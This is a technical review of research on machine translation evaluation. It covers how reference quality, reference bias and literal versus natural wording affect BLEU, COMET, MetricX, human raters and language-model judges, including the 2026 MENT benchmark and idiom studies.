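References C and D were almost equally accurate, yet BLEU agreed with the annotators on about 70 of the 78 system pairs with C and only about 54 with D. Reference A had more than twice D's penalty but gave better rankings for most metrics. Prism hardly changed between references, but with reference C, BLEU ranked the systems more accurately. Freitag and colleagues could not explain the difference between C and D and left it as an open problem.

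References with serious errors had a much clearer effect. In the same competition, annotators gave the English reference for Chinese–English translations of TED talks 5.52 penalty points per segment, equivalent to more than one major error and worse than every machine translation. With that reference, the metrics ranked on average 42% of system pairs in the same order as the annotators, which is worse than guessing. With a new reference that had a penalty of 0.42, the average rose to 64%, and BLEU's agreement with the annotators rose from 30% to 65%.

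The bad reference was probably the original English transcript, and the Chinese source a translation of it, because TED's volunteers translate from English into other languages. Some of the "errors" would then be places where the Chinese translator had departed from the speaker. The reference would have been natural English that didn't match the text the systems had to translate.

*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of two English–German references had a higher penalty than the best machine translation (0.91 against 0.79). The organisers confirmed that this reference contained errors. In 2023, a Chinese–English reference by a professional translator received 4.83 penalty points per segment, worse than 11 of the 15 machine translations.

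Freitag and the other organisers responded in 2023 by building a new reference from the translations they already had. For each segment, they took the version with the lowest MQM penalty, whether a person or a machine had written it, and broke ties at random. It averaged 0.66 penalty points. Only 209 of its 1,177 segments came from the original reference, while 314 came from GPT-4. With this reference, every reference-based metric agreed better with the human ratings, for both whole systems and single segments.

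Part of that improvement comes from the method itself, because the same ratings were used to select the references and to evaluate the metrics. When GPT-4's translation of a segment is chosen as the reference, it matches that reference exactly and gets a top metric score, and the annotators had also rated it highly. The organisers warn of cherry-picking for this reason.

For English–German, the same procedure lowered the reference's penalty from 2.96 to 0.87, but segment-level correlations hardly changed, and some system-level correlations rose while others fell. The original reference had already scored better than every machine translation.

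### One expensive reference or several ordinary ones

Zouhar and Bojar compared references of different quality and price for the same English–Czech news, a subset of WMT's 2020 test. Two came from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best translation they could produce. Six metrics used each reference, and the table shows how well their scores agreed with human ratings of single segments, measured by Kendall's τ. These values are much lower than those for whole systems because a single sentence gives a metric little evidence.

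| Reference | BLEU | COMET-22 | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agency 1 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Standard agency 2 | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| All four, scores averaged | 0.134 | 0.199 | 0.166 |

The scholars' translation was the best and most expensive, but not the most useful. They kept the meaning but often restructured sentences, partly to avoid translationese and partly because Czech uses word order to separate new information from old. Zouhar and Bojar think this made their translation harder to match with machine output that still sounded translated. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", the best human version opens with the European elite and ends with the students. A correct machine translation that follows the English order scores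 10 BLEU against this version and 100 against a more literal reference. The 2020 COMET metric also gave that output a much lower score with the freer reference (78, compared with 131), so the problem affected learned metrics too.

Averaging scores across several references helped all the metrics, and overlap metrics most. Taking the highest score for each segment worked about as well on average. When the researchers drew references at random from a larger pool that included corrected versions, most of the gain came from the first seven. They also worked out how to spend a limited budget, assuming that the high-quality agency charged twice the standard price and the scholars three times. With a budget two or three times the cost of the cheapest test set, buying high-quality references for some segments was better than buying a second cheap reference for all of them. With more money, several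 references per segment became worthwhile.

The study covers one small data set and one language pair, and it cannot show how the references would rank whole systems. Its human ratings come from WMT's 2020 campaign, in which English–German raters put the paraphrased reference last. If the Czech raters also preferred literal text, their ratings would have made the scholars' reference look less useful than it was.

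### When a better reference gives a better ranking

The 2020 paraphrase study found that a reference with higher adequacy ratings does not necessarily rank systems better, whereas the TED and Chinese–English results show that reference quality matters a great deal. Much of this conflict is explained by how bad the worst references were. All the references in the 2020 study scored above 80 out of 100 for adequacy, while those that made the metrics unreliable in 2021 and 2023 were worse than the output of most of the systems being evaluated. When a reference contains a mistranslation, the metric also gives credit to any output with the same mistake, so its ranking can even reverse.

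Once a reference is reliably accurate, improving it further seems to matter much less. The 2023 English–German result fits this. The Czech study does too: when professional translators corrected its references, average agreement with the raters rose by 0.025 for the worst reference and only 0.002 for the scholars'. Freitag and his co-organisers left open whether a reference must be better than the systems it evaluates, a question that matters more as machine translation improves.

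The effect of style is less clear. Paraphrased references ranked the 2019 systems better, but the scholars' restructured references did worse than ordinary professional translations. This may be partly because the Czech study scored sentences one at a time, while the 2019 test scored systems over 1,997 sentences. A free reference produces few n-gram matches, so BLEU is very noisy for one sentence, but much of that noise averages out over a large test set. Zouhar and Bojar also expected references like the scholars' to work better as systems based on large language models came to sound less translated.

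The difference between references C and D in 2021 fits neither explanation, because both were accurate and the test compared whole systems. Their word order would be worth comparing using the alignment distance from the 2020 study. D's poor rankings would count against the case for paraphrased references if D is the freer translation, and support it if D is the more literal one.

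## Judges that see the reference: human raters, learned metrics and language models

BLEU cannot recognise a paraphrase, so a free translation loses points against any reference with different wording. A person can usually tell when two sentences mean the same thing, and learned metrics and language models can to some extent. Even so, the style of the reference influences all of these judges, not only its meaning. The evidence that natural translations lose points as a result is stronger for metrics than for people.

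### Raters who see only a reference

Because bilingual raters are scarce, many evaluation campaigns have shown raters a reference instead of the source and asked how much of its meaning the machine translation expresses. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the ratings depend on which reference the raters see. They took Chinese news sentences that each had four professional English references, and chose 100 machine translations whose similarity to the four references varied most. Twenty English speakers in four groups rated all 100 on a five-point scale, and each group saw a different reference. Five bilingual raters judged the same translations against the Chinese source.

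The four groups of raters, each with a different reference, gave average scores of 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. For the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you", the average was 3.4 among raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.8 among those who saw "But you can't choose that". It was 2.0 in both the group that saw "However, you cannot choose yourself" and the group that saw "However, not everything is up to you to decide".

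Fomicheva and Specia treat the four references as having the same meaning. But "not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control", and a rater who compared meanings perfectly would still mark the translation down against it. Some of the effect therefore comes from a reference's meaning rather than its wording.

Fomicheva and Specia's main evidence was agreement between raters, measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was low in all three groups, at 0.197 for pairs who saw the same reference, 0.163 for pairs who saw different ones, and 0.190 for pairs who worked from the source. They found the difference of 0.034 between the first two groups statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

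Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reran the released code and found mistakes in the confidence intervals. The intervals covered too small a share of the resampled results. The code also drew 50 samples instead of the 100 stated in the original paper, used only 20 pairs of raters in each, and sampled without replacement. After they corrected these mistakes, the intervals for the same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped.

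That result means only that the data could not establish a difference in agreement. One part of the reanalysis is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues note that the average scores of raters who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97, while the group averages differed by only 0.76. But each group average covers five people, whose individual differences partly cancel out. Within the four groups, the gap between the strictest and most lenient rater ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. If raters joined groups at random, differences of that size would separate the highest and lowest group averages by only about 0.3. The actual gap is more than twice that, so the reference probably did affect how strictly people scored.

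Ma's team then ran a new experiment to test whether raters penalise unusual wording. Professional translators who did not know its purpose corrected the 100 Chinese–English and 70 English–Spanish machine translations, working from the source. In two separate runs, crowd workers rated each machine translation against an ordinary reference and against its corrected version. A corrected version should differ from the machine translation only where the translation was wrong. If raters were biased against unusual wording, some translations would score well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference.

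Ratings against the ordinary reference and ratings against the corrected versions mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish. BLEU with the ordinary reference had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the ratings against the corrected versions. One translation in each set stood out. In the Chinese–English case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man", the system wrote *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), and the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Both are possible translations, but their meanings differ.

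The paper finds no significant evidence of reference bias in human ratings, although later work sometimes cites it as showing the opposite. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes it as extending the 2016 finding and showing stronger bias when references are poor, but the paper reports neither. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) summarises it correctly.

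The new experiment shows that people recognise paraphrases far better than BLEU does. It is less informative about strong modern systems, because the Chinese–English translations came from a data set released in 2006 and raters gave them less than 3 out of 5 on average. A high correlation across such uneven output can hide small, consistent penalties among the best translations, just as a high Kendall's τ can.

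Raters in WMT's 2019 German–English campaign still saw a reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that this design has another drawback, since raters who score against the reference cannot also compare it with the systems. The paper re-evaluated the language pair with raters who worked from the source.

### How COMET combines its three inputs

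Metrics that only compare the output with the reference have no other evidence of what the source means. BERTScore and YiSi-1 are of this kind, and both ranked the 2019 English–German systems better with paraphrased references. COMET also takes in the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe how it produces a score:

1. A multilingual language model reads the source, the output and the reference separately and turns each word or word fragment into a vector.
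2. The metric averages the vectors of each text into one vector: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference.
3. It joins six vectors into one long vector, x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|], where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and |h − r| is the absolute difference between them.
4. A small neural network converts x into a score. Training adjusts the whole model until its scores are close to human ratings.

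The language model is multilingual, so a sentence and its translation should get similar vectors, and a good translation should have a small |h − s|. But the match between languages is imperfect, and comparing two sentences in the same language gives a clearer signal.

The design gives the reference more weight than the source by including the reference vector itself but not the source vector. When Rei's team tried adding the source vector, τ improved in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009. They left it out, reasoning that the most important information comes from the reference.

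The source still helps through the combined terms. The team trained two versions of a related model on 2017 ratings of translations out of English, one with only the reference and one with both inputs. On 2018 data, including the source raised τ by 0.024 to 0.051 for translation out of English and by 0.107 to 0.155 for translation into English. The gain into English is larger partly because the reference-only version's training data contained no English.

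COMET averages the word vectors of each text into a single vector. This discards most of the explicit word order, although the word vectors retain some of it. COMET should therefore penalise a restructured sentence less than BLEU does, but its design does not guarantee this.

### Replacing the source or the reference

Gain's team tested how much hybrid metrics, which use both the source and the reference, rely on each. The team took 6,902 good translations, in 14 directions between English and another language, from *ACES*, whose test items each pair a good translation with a flawed one. They scored each good translation with its own source and reference, then with only the source swapped for one from an unrelated item, and then with only the reference swapped.

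A metric that judged accuracy against the source should give a much lower score when the source is wrong, because the output no longer translates it, and only a slightly lower score when the reference is wrong, because the output is as accurate as before. The table gives average scores, and lower is better for MetricX. The last column gives the share of translations whose score changed more with the wrong reference than with the wrong source.

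| Metric | Directions | Original | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Reference effect larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | German–English | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.428 | 100% |
| COMET | All 14 | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 99.54% |
| xCOMET-XXL | German–English | 0.866 | 0.447 | 0.236 | 97.4% |
| xCOMET-XXL | All 14 | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24 | German–English | 3.20 | 9.71 | 16.73 | 99.4% |
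| MetricX-24 | All 14 | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 74.9% |

COMET's German–English score fell by 0.044 with the wrong source and by 0.462 with the wrong reference, about ten times as much. Translations paired with an unrelated source kept 95% of their score because they still matched the reference.

xCOMET, a version of COMET that also learns to mark errors, responds much more to the source. Across all directions, the wrong reference had 1.5 times the effect of the wrong source. For MetricX-24 the ratio was 1.3, but the average hides a difference between directions. For translation into English, the reference had the larger effect on 95.6% of items, compared with 46.9% for translation out of English. For English–German, the wrong source did more damage on about 70% of items. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever input is in English. They could not test this, because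 every direction had English on one side.

A metric can rely on the reference without favouring literal output. If a metric ignored the source but recognised every paraphrase of the reference, its score would fall sharply with an unrelated reference and stay the same with an unrelated source, the most extreme result possible in this test. It would still score a literal and a natural translation equally if both were accurate.

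The test is also extreme, because benchmark references are rarely unrelated to their sources. Kim's team also looked at ordinary mistakes. WMT's 2024 English–German test had two human references, and the team treated one as a system's output and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments in which raters had found no error in the version being scored. xCOMET gave this version an average of 0.961 when the reference was also free of errors and 0.910 when it contained an error. CometKiwi, which does not use the reference, had a slightly larger drop, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were therefore probably harder to translate, and there is no sign that xCOMET penalised accurate translations for mistakes in the reference.

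In their main benchmark, Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged the references. In one condition, they replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, so a German output might have a Korean reference. This worsened MetricX-24's score by only 0.78 points, compared with 7.11 when they used the neighbouring sentence in the correct language. They count this tolerance as a failure. For reference bias it is mildly encouraging, because a German output and a Korean reference share almost no words, so the metric must have compared their meanings or relied on the source.

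Their most striking result is that swapping names in a reference raised scores, by 43 points on average for chrF. The new names are unlikely to explain this, because a different name should reduce the overlap between output and reference, and the gain did shrink as the team swapped more names. The edited references may have been closer to the outputs for some other reason, such as the way a language model wrote them.

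### Direct tests with accurate paraphrases

*Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) provides more direct evidence. It tested metrics on a paraphrase that shared few words with the reference and a sentence that shared many words with the reference but meant something else. On data adapted from the work of Freitag and colleagues, the metrics clearly gave higher scores to the sentence with the wrong meaning.

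*ACES* (2022) isolates the effect of a single word. For some real translation errors, it provides two corrected versions, one with the reference's word and one with a synonym. Reference-based metrics were much better at telling the corrected translation from the faulty one when the correction used the reference's word. The difference was much smaller for metrics that do not use a reference, so the synonyms themselves cannot account for all of it. This is good evidence that reference-based metrics penalise accurate word choices that differ from the reference.

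*ACES* (2023) found the same pattern in the following year's metrics. It also tested the metrics on wrong translations that shared most of their words with the reference. Reference-based metrics got about 53% of pairs right on average, barely better than guessing, while reference-free metrics got about 64%. On a score similar to Kendall's τ, these averages are 0.05 and 0.27, each with a margin of ±0.16, so the gap is uncertain.

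These tests probably overstate the harm in an ordinary ranking, because they deliberately make the wrong translation resemble the reference, and real systems' wrong translations seldom resemble it so closely. The tests also change words more than structure, and the evidence on restructured sentences like the Harlem paraphrases is mixed. In Zouhar and Bojar's Czech study, the 2020 COMET metric gave a correct translation a much lower score against a restructured reference than against a literal one. But in the 2020 metrics competition, COMET was one of the few metrics whose scores reflected the true quality of the human paraphrase.

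A cleaner experiment would take pairs of literal and natural translations that professionals rate as equally accurate, and score both against a literal reference and then a natural one. If the higher-scoring translation changed with the reference, the size of the change in scores would measure the bias directly.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can rate a translation when prompted with the source, the reference or both. To test which inputs help, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, asked GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to score translations from WMT's 2022 test from 0 to 100. They compared the scores with ratings by professional annotators. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The system accuracy column gives pairwise accuracy over whole systems, and the other columns give Kendall's τ for single segments.

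| Input besides the translation | System accuracy | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.759 | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Source | 0.876 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
| Reference | 0.891 | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Source and reference | 0.876 | 0.255 | 0.274 | 0.211 |

GPT-3.5 did best when given the reference but not the source, and adding the source made it worse in every column. Even with only the translation, it did much better than chance, probably because it judged fluency, which tends to go with quality.

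Huang's team measured each input's contribution by its Shapley value, the average effect of adding it over every order in which the inputs could be added. For English–German, adding the source to the translation alone raised τ from 0.181 to 0.212, but adding it when the reference was already there lowered τ from 0.284 to 0.255. These effects average 0.001, so the source contributed almost nothing. Adding the reference raised τ by 0.103 without the source and by 0.043 with it, an average of 0.073.

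The other models mostly followed this pattern, though the smaller ones were erratic. Llama 2 70B, for instance, reached a system accuracy of 0.887 with the reference and 0.843 with both inputs. Training Llama 2 7B on human error annotations improved its agreement with raters, but the model still generally did better on single segments with the reference than with the source.

In a separate test, the team checked whether the models could find obvious mistakes. It gave them 50 English–German translations, each with a serious error such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a missing negation, and only the source text for comparison. Llama 2 70B marked the full error in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 55%. Fewer than a fifth of the words that either model flagged belonged to the error.

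These results describe models from 2023, and Huang and colleagues lacked the resources to test GPT-4. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the effect may be out of date. However, a 2025 analysis of ACES items, which Gain's team summarise, found that judges based on language models often fail when only the source shows which translation is better. Like the replacement test, this is evidence that the judges use the source poorly, but it does not show that they prefer literal translations.

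*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) shows a language model two answers to the same query, one written by a human and the other made by machine-translating that text into another language and back, which adds translationese. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and its bias score is the share of consistent verdicts that favour the machine-translated version. If a model gave the same verdict in both orders on 80 of 100 pairs and chose the machine-translated text in 20 of those, its score would be 20/80 = 0.25. Round-trip translation can also introduce errors, so a judge that rejects the machine-translated version may be reacting to a mistake rather than to style. Such errors would not as easily explain a score above 0.5.

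### Should accuracy be judged against the source?

Fomicheva and Specia recommend judging translations against the source text unless a task allows very few correct answers. Gain and colleagues extend this to automatic metrics, arguing that a translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of the source, and that a reference is only one translator's version of that meaning.

They illustrate this with the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." "His" could refer to either man, and a translator may have to choose one, or may do so out of habit. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a reference-based metric will penalise a translation that makes it Ravi's or keeps the ambiguity, although the source permits both readings.

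Mistakes in references strengthen the argument. Kim's team found that annotators in WMT's MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024 marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year.

Gain's team therefore want accuracy to be judged against the source, with the reference only as supporting evidence. They propose making quality estimation a primary method rather than a fallback for when no reference exists. For metrics that use both inputs, they suggest scoring accuracy against the source separately from similarity to the reference, removing references at random during training, and training on examples with deliberately mismatched inputs. A language model could rate accuracy before it sees the reference. They also want developers to report how well a metric uses the source separately from how well it agrees with human raters.

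The strongest practical objection is that reference-based judging often works better. In Huang's experiments, GPT-3.5 agreed with professional annotators most when it was given the reference but not the source, and a metric's main purpose is to predict expert ratings. Gain and colleagues answer that removing the source for this reason means designing the metric around a weakness of the model. That is a good argument for building better metrics, but a researcher comparing two systems today still needs the most accurate metric available.

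Kim and colleagues note that a reference can also contain information that a single source sentence lacks. A translator who has read the whole article may know that the rejected proposal was Mohan's. The reference is then right, and a metric given only the isolated sentence will wrongly accept a translation that says the proposal was Ravi's. Gain's team agree that context can settle an ambiguity, so this is mainly an objection to comparing sentences one at a time. Giving the metric the whole source document would answer it, provided the metric can use a long text in another language.

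There are also still practical reasons to give human raters references. Ma and colleagues argue that judging against the source takes longer, depends on how well each rater knows the language, and excludes most potential raters. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) found that raters who saw each translation in context but not the source reached results comparable to those of bilingual raters.

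Judging against the source stops one translator's wording from setting the standard, but raters can still prefer literal output, as the WMT raters who ranked the linguists' paraphrase last in 2020 seem to have done. A quality estimation model trained on such ratings could learn the same preference. Gain's team ask for benchmarks that include valid translations worded differently from the reference. To reveal a preference for literal output, such benchmarks would also need accurate translations whose structure differs from the source's.

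## Text that cannot be translated literally: a 2026 test of metrics

Word-for-word translations of news are often stiff but accurate, whereas those of slang, idioms and verse can lose the meaning altogether. A metric that favours literal translations of such text can therefore reward errors as well as a style. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) builds a benchmark from this kind of material to test which automatic metrics still agree with human judgments.

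### The texts, the systems and the ratings

The MENT benchmark has 753 source passages, 398 to be translated from Chinese into English and 355 from English into Chinese. They form four groups of similar size: social media posts full of slang and puns, texts with idioms or culture-specific terms, poetry, and literary prose. The team used a language model to screen for passages that are hard to translate and then checked them by hand, so the benchmark is deliberately harder than ordinary text.

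Ten systems translated every passage. They range from NLLB, a conventional translation model, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two annotators with translation degrees rated each of the 7,530 translations from 0 to 4, and the benchmark uses their average. A 0 means the translation loses the meaning, a 2 that it is understandable but skewed or literal, a 3 that it is accurate but not fluent, and a 4 that it is accurate and natural. When two annotators disagreed too much about the ten translations of a passage, the team had the translations rated again.

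For most passages, annotators chose the best of five translations from Gemini 3.0 Pro as the reference, and corrected 29% of their choices. The Chinese poems came from a collection that already had professional translations, and the team used those instead.

### How the three families of scorer did

Tian's team combined twelve figures into one "meta score". For each translation direction, they compared a metric with the annotators at two levels, whole systems and single passages. At each level they calculated pairwise accuracy, Pearson's correlation and Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. The meta score is the plain average of the twelve figures, multiplied by 100. COMET scored 69.0. A metric that guessed at random would score about 17, because its accuracy would be near 50% and its correlations near zero.

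The table gives the meta score and two of its components. Ten systems form 45 pairs in each direction, so a scorer can order at most 90 pairs correctly. The passage column gives Pearson's correlation for single passages, first for translation into English, then into Chinese.

| Scorer | Uses reference | Meta score | System pairs right (of 90) | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Yes | 69.0 | 77 | 0.50, 0.50 |
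| BLEU | Yes | 64.9 | 78 | 0.30, 0.37 |
| MetricX-24 | Yes | 56.2 | 63 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| CometKiwi | No | 42.8 | 45 | 0.39, 0.38 |
| MetricX-24 | No | 41.7 | 47 | 0.32, 0.42 |
| MetricX-23 | No | 31.9 | 37 | 0.15, 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a score | No | 77.2 | 80 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, asked to list errors by type | No | 68.7 | 78 | 0.56, 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, asked to find and count errors | No | 47.4 | 71 | −0.06, 0.12 |
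| RATE | No | 80.4 | 84 | 0.75, 0.65 |

Reference-based metrics performed fairly well. Tian and colleagues explain that the reference supplies the right equivalent for a non-literal expression, so the metric does not have to work out its meaning. The two MetricX-24 rows support this, since the same model performs 14.5 points better with the reference than without it.

The quality estimation models did much worse. CometKiwi ordered exactly half of the system pairs correctly, no better than chance. But on single passages it was slightly better than BLEU, so it could still distinguish some good translations from bad ones. This pattern fits a consistent bias towards literal translations, which, unlike random errors, would not average out over a whole test set. Tian's team attribute the failure to training mainly on literal or formal text, but they did not test this explanation.

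### When a natural reference protects a free translation

BLEU surprisingly beat every learned metric in the study except COMET. The references probably helped, because most are lightly corrected output from a strong language model. The better systems in the test were also language models, which may produce similar free translations.

The Chinese poems allow a check on this because they are the only group with professional human references. In the other three Chinese–English groups, BLEU put between 12 and 19 more system pairs in the right order than CometKiwi did. On the Chinese poems its lead was only two pairs (34 against 32), and its correlation with the ratings of single passages was 0.06, compared with CometKiwi's 0.38. On the English poems, whose references came from Gemini, BLEU's lead was 16 pairs. Each poetry result covers only about a hundred passages, and the two sets of poems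 differ in more than their references. Even so, a free reference seems to keep a free translation from being penalised only if both depart from the literal wording in the same way. This is more likely with idioms and slang, which usually have a few standard equivalents, than with a line of verse, which can be translated well in many ways.

### Literal idioms and reference-free metrics

In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) test directly whether reference-free metrics favour literal output. They wrote 163 English sentences containing idioms and gave each a literal and an idiomatic translation, spread over nine languages. The literal French for "I have other fish to fry today" is *J'ai d'autres poissons à frire aujourd'hui*, which keeps the fish and the frying but makes no sense as an idiom. French speakers say *J'ai d'autres chats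 à fouetter*, "I have other cats to whip".

The team also joined these sentences into longer passages and had 21 models score everything without a reference. For each model and language, they divided the average score of the literal versions by that of the idiomatic ones. They inverted the ratio for MetricX, where lower scores are better, so a ratio above 1 always means that the literal versions scored better.

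| Scorer | Languages where literal scored higher (of 9) | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 9 | 1.07–1.45 |
| CometKiwi XL (2023) | 8 | 0.89–2.34 |
| MetricX-23 XL | 9 | 1.09–1.92 |
| MetricX-24 XL | 0 | 0.65–0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, a small language model | 8 | 0.95–1.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a larger language model | 0 | 0.28–0.49 |

Most of the scorers favoured the literal versions in at least some languages, though larger and newer models did so less. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that a model must have memorised an idiom and its equivalent to recognise the match, and that bigger models memorise more. Only Gemma 4 31B also reliably ranked three-sentence passages by how many of their sentences were literal. The longer passages are all built from the same 15 to 38 sentences per language, so the thousands of test items provide far less evidence than thousands of independent items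 would.

This is good evidence that metrics can favour literal output even without a reference, but that preference does not fully explain the MENT results. Tian's team used the XL versions of CometKiwi and MetricX-24, which both scored the idiomatic versions higher in Chinese. Yet both ranked English–Chinese systems on MENT at close to chance. The models' failure to interpret slang and metaphors may have mattered as much as any preference for literal wording. The literal versions in the idiom test are also wrong, so the test provides no evidence about accurate translations that differ only in structure.

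### Language models as judges

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators better than COMET did, even without a reference. It did so with a short prompt that showed the source and the translation and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Prompts that asked the model to find errors did worse, and the one that had it count major and minor errors was little better than CometKiwi overall. The short prompt's advantage may partly reflect the annotation, because Tian's annotators also gave one overall score. The team had rejected error marking for this material because they considered that a misread idiom spoils the whole sentence rather than a span of it.

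Judges of this kind have two weaknesses on such text: they may not know recent slang, and their scores are inconsistent. The team's own method, RATE, tries to fix both by letting a controlling model call on others:

1. The controller reads the source and the translation. If the source contains an expression that it cannot explain, it asks a search model to look the expression up on the web, and it keeps the answer for other translations of the same passage.
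2. GPT-4o scores the translation on the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, using these notes. It also reports how confident it is and lists any expressions it may have misunderstood.
3. If there are such expressions, the controller searches again. If confidence is below 0.9, a further model compares the translation with one that already has a score, twice, in both orders. Two wins over a translation with an equal or higher score add a point, and a win and a tie add half a point. Losses lower the score in the same way.
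4. The controller gives the final score, after ten rounds at most.

One of the team's examples is the Chinese post 夺笋啊, which literally means "snatch bamboo shoots" but is a pun on a similar-sounding phrase meaning "how mean". After a web search, RATE gave "I'm not going to take it" a 0 and "So savage. That's brutal. How mean." a 4. GPT-4o gave "How ridiculous!" a 2 with a confidence of 0.8, and a comparison with a weaker translation confirmed the score.

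RATE's meta score of 80.4 is 3.2 points above that of the simple prompt, but the whole gain comes from Chinese–English, where RATE scored 83.3 and the prompt 76.7. The two were level into Chinese (77.4 and 77.7). Removing the search model lowered RATE's score by 5.1 points into English and 0.5 into Chinese, and without search or comparison it fell to 76.8, just below the simple prompt. Most of its advantage therefore comes from looking up Chinese expressions. On ordinary English–German text from WMT 2023, RATE ranked whole systems as well as any metric, but its correlation with ratings of single segments was only 0.39, compared with 0.63 for the reference-free version of MetricX-23, which scored worst on MENT.

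GPT-4o was also one of the ten systems tested. This is a potential problem because a language model used as a judge tends to favour its own output, according to the literature review in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026). When Tian and colleagues used GLM-4.6 as the judge instead, the simple prompt scored 77.6 and RATE 81.1, so the results do not depend on one judge. However, the ten systems also included an older GLM model.

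All ten systems in MENT were machines, so it provides no evidence of how these judges treat a free translation by a person. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by a set of cooperating language models. Fifteen keen readers compared the texts passage by passage and chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons. Every automatic metric tested, including language models as judges, favoured the machine version. The readers did not see the originals, so they could judge the English but not its accuracy, and the study did not test whether literalness explained the results. Still, the results show that a judge that ranks machine translations well may undervalue human ones.

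### How literal current systems are

The harm a literal reference does today depends partly on how literal current systems are compared with people. Translation scholars have long proposed the deliteralization hypothesis, which holds that translators start close to the source and move away from it as they revise. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) tested it on people and machines in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, using 960 English segments. Each segment had a human translation into 54 languages or regional varieties and a second version corrected by a human editor.

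They measured literalness with an index that combines six measures of closeness to the source:

L = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is one measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within a language pair. Three measures compare the meanings of words or whole segments across languages, one counts how many words have a counterpart, and two compare grammar. The weights w sum to 1 and are larger for measures that better separated literal from idiomatic translations in the idiom sentences. They range from 0.12 to 0.20, and the two grammatical measures together account for only a quarter of the index. The team also tried counting how often word links cross, a measure similar to the alignment distance Freitag's group used, but dropped it because it separated literal from idiomatic translations poorly. The index therefore reflects word choice more than word order, which is the kind of literalness that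 BLEU rewards most.

The table gives the index for first translations, and a higher index means a more literal translation. The error score, where lower is better, comes from MetricX-24, which compared each translation with the corrected human version. The index covers only translations with an error score of 5 or less.

| Translator | Literalness | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 0.582 | 3.0 |
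| Gemma 4 31B | 0.594 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.611 | 6.3 |
| NLLB 3.3B, usual search | 0.615 | 6.9 |
| NLLB 3.3B, random sampling | 0.583 | 13.3 |

Human translators were the least literal, but the best language model closed nearly two thirds of the gap between them and NLLB. The last two rows show the same NLLB model. Drawing each word at random, instead of searching for the most probable translation, made its output about as free as a human's but far less accurate.

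Revision made both human and machine translations less literal, as predicted. Human editors lowered the index from 0.582 to 0.576. When the researchers asked language models to improve their own translations up to four times, the output became freer with nearly every attempt, and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.525 on the fifth. The paper calls this decline strict, but in its separate results for French, some models' scores rise slightly in later attempts. It also describes Qwen as more literal than people throughout, although Qwen's final score of about 0.572 is below the human one. The models chose how many attempts to make, and the index for the fifth attempt covers only about a sixth as many translations as the index for the first. Some of the drop may therefore come from which segments the models chose to keep revising.

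Gemma's error score was best on the second attempt, at 3.4, and worsened to 4.1 by the fifth. These figures can't show whether the freer versions had lost some accuracy or MetricX-24 was penalising them for moving away from the reference.

When language models edited human drafts, they rewrote 87% to 99% of them, while human editors changed about half. Human editors were slightly more likely to change a literal draft, and the models were slightly more likely to change a free one. The paper presents this as an inversion of human priorities, but the correlations are tiny (0.03 for people, and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models).

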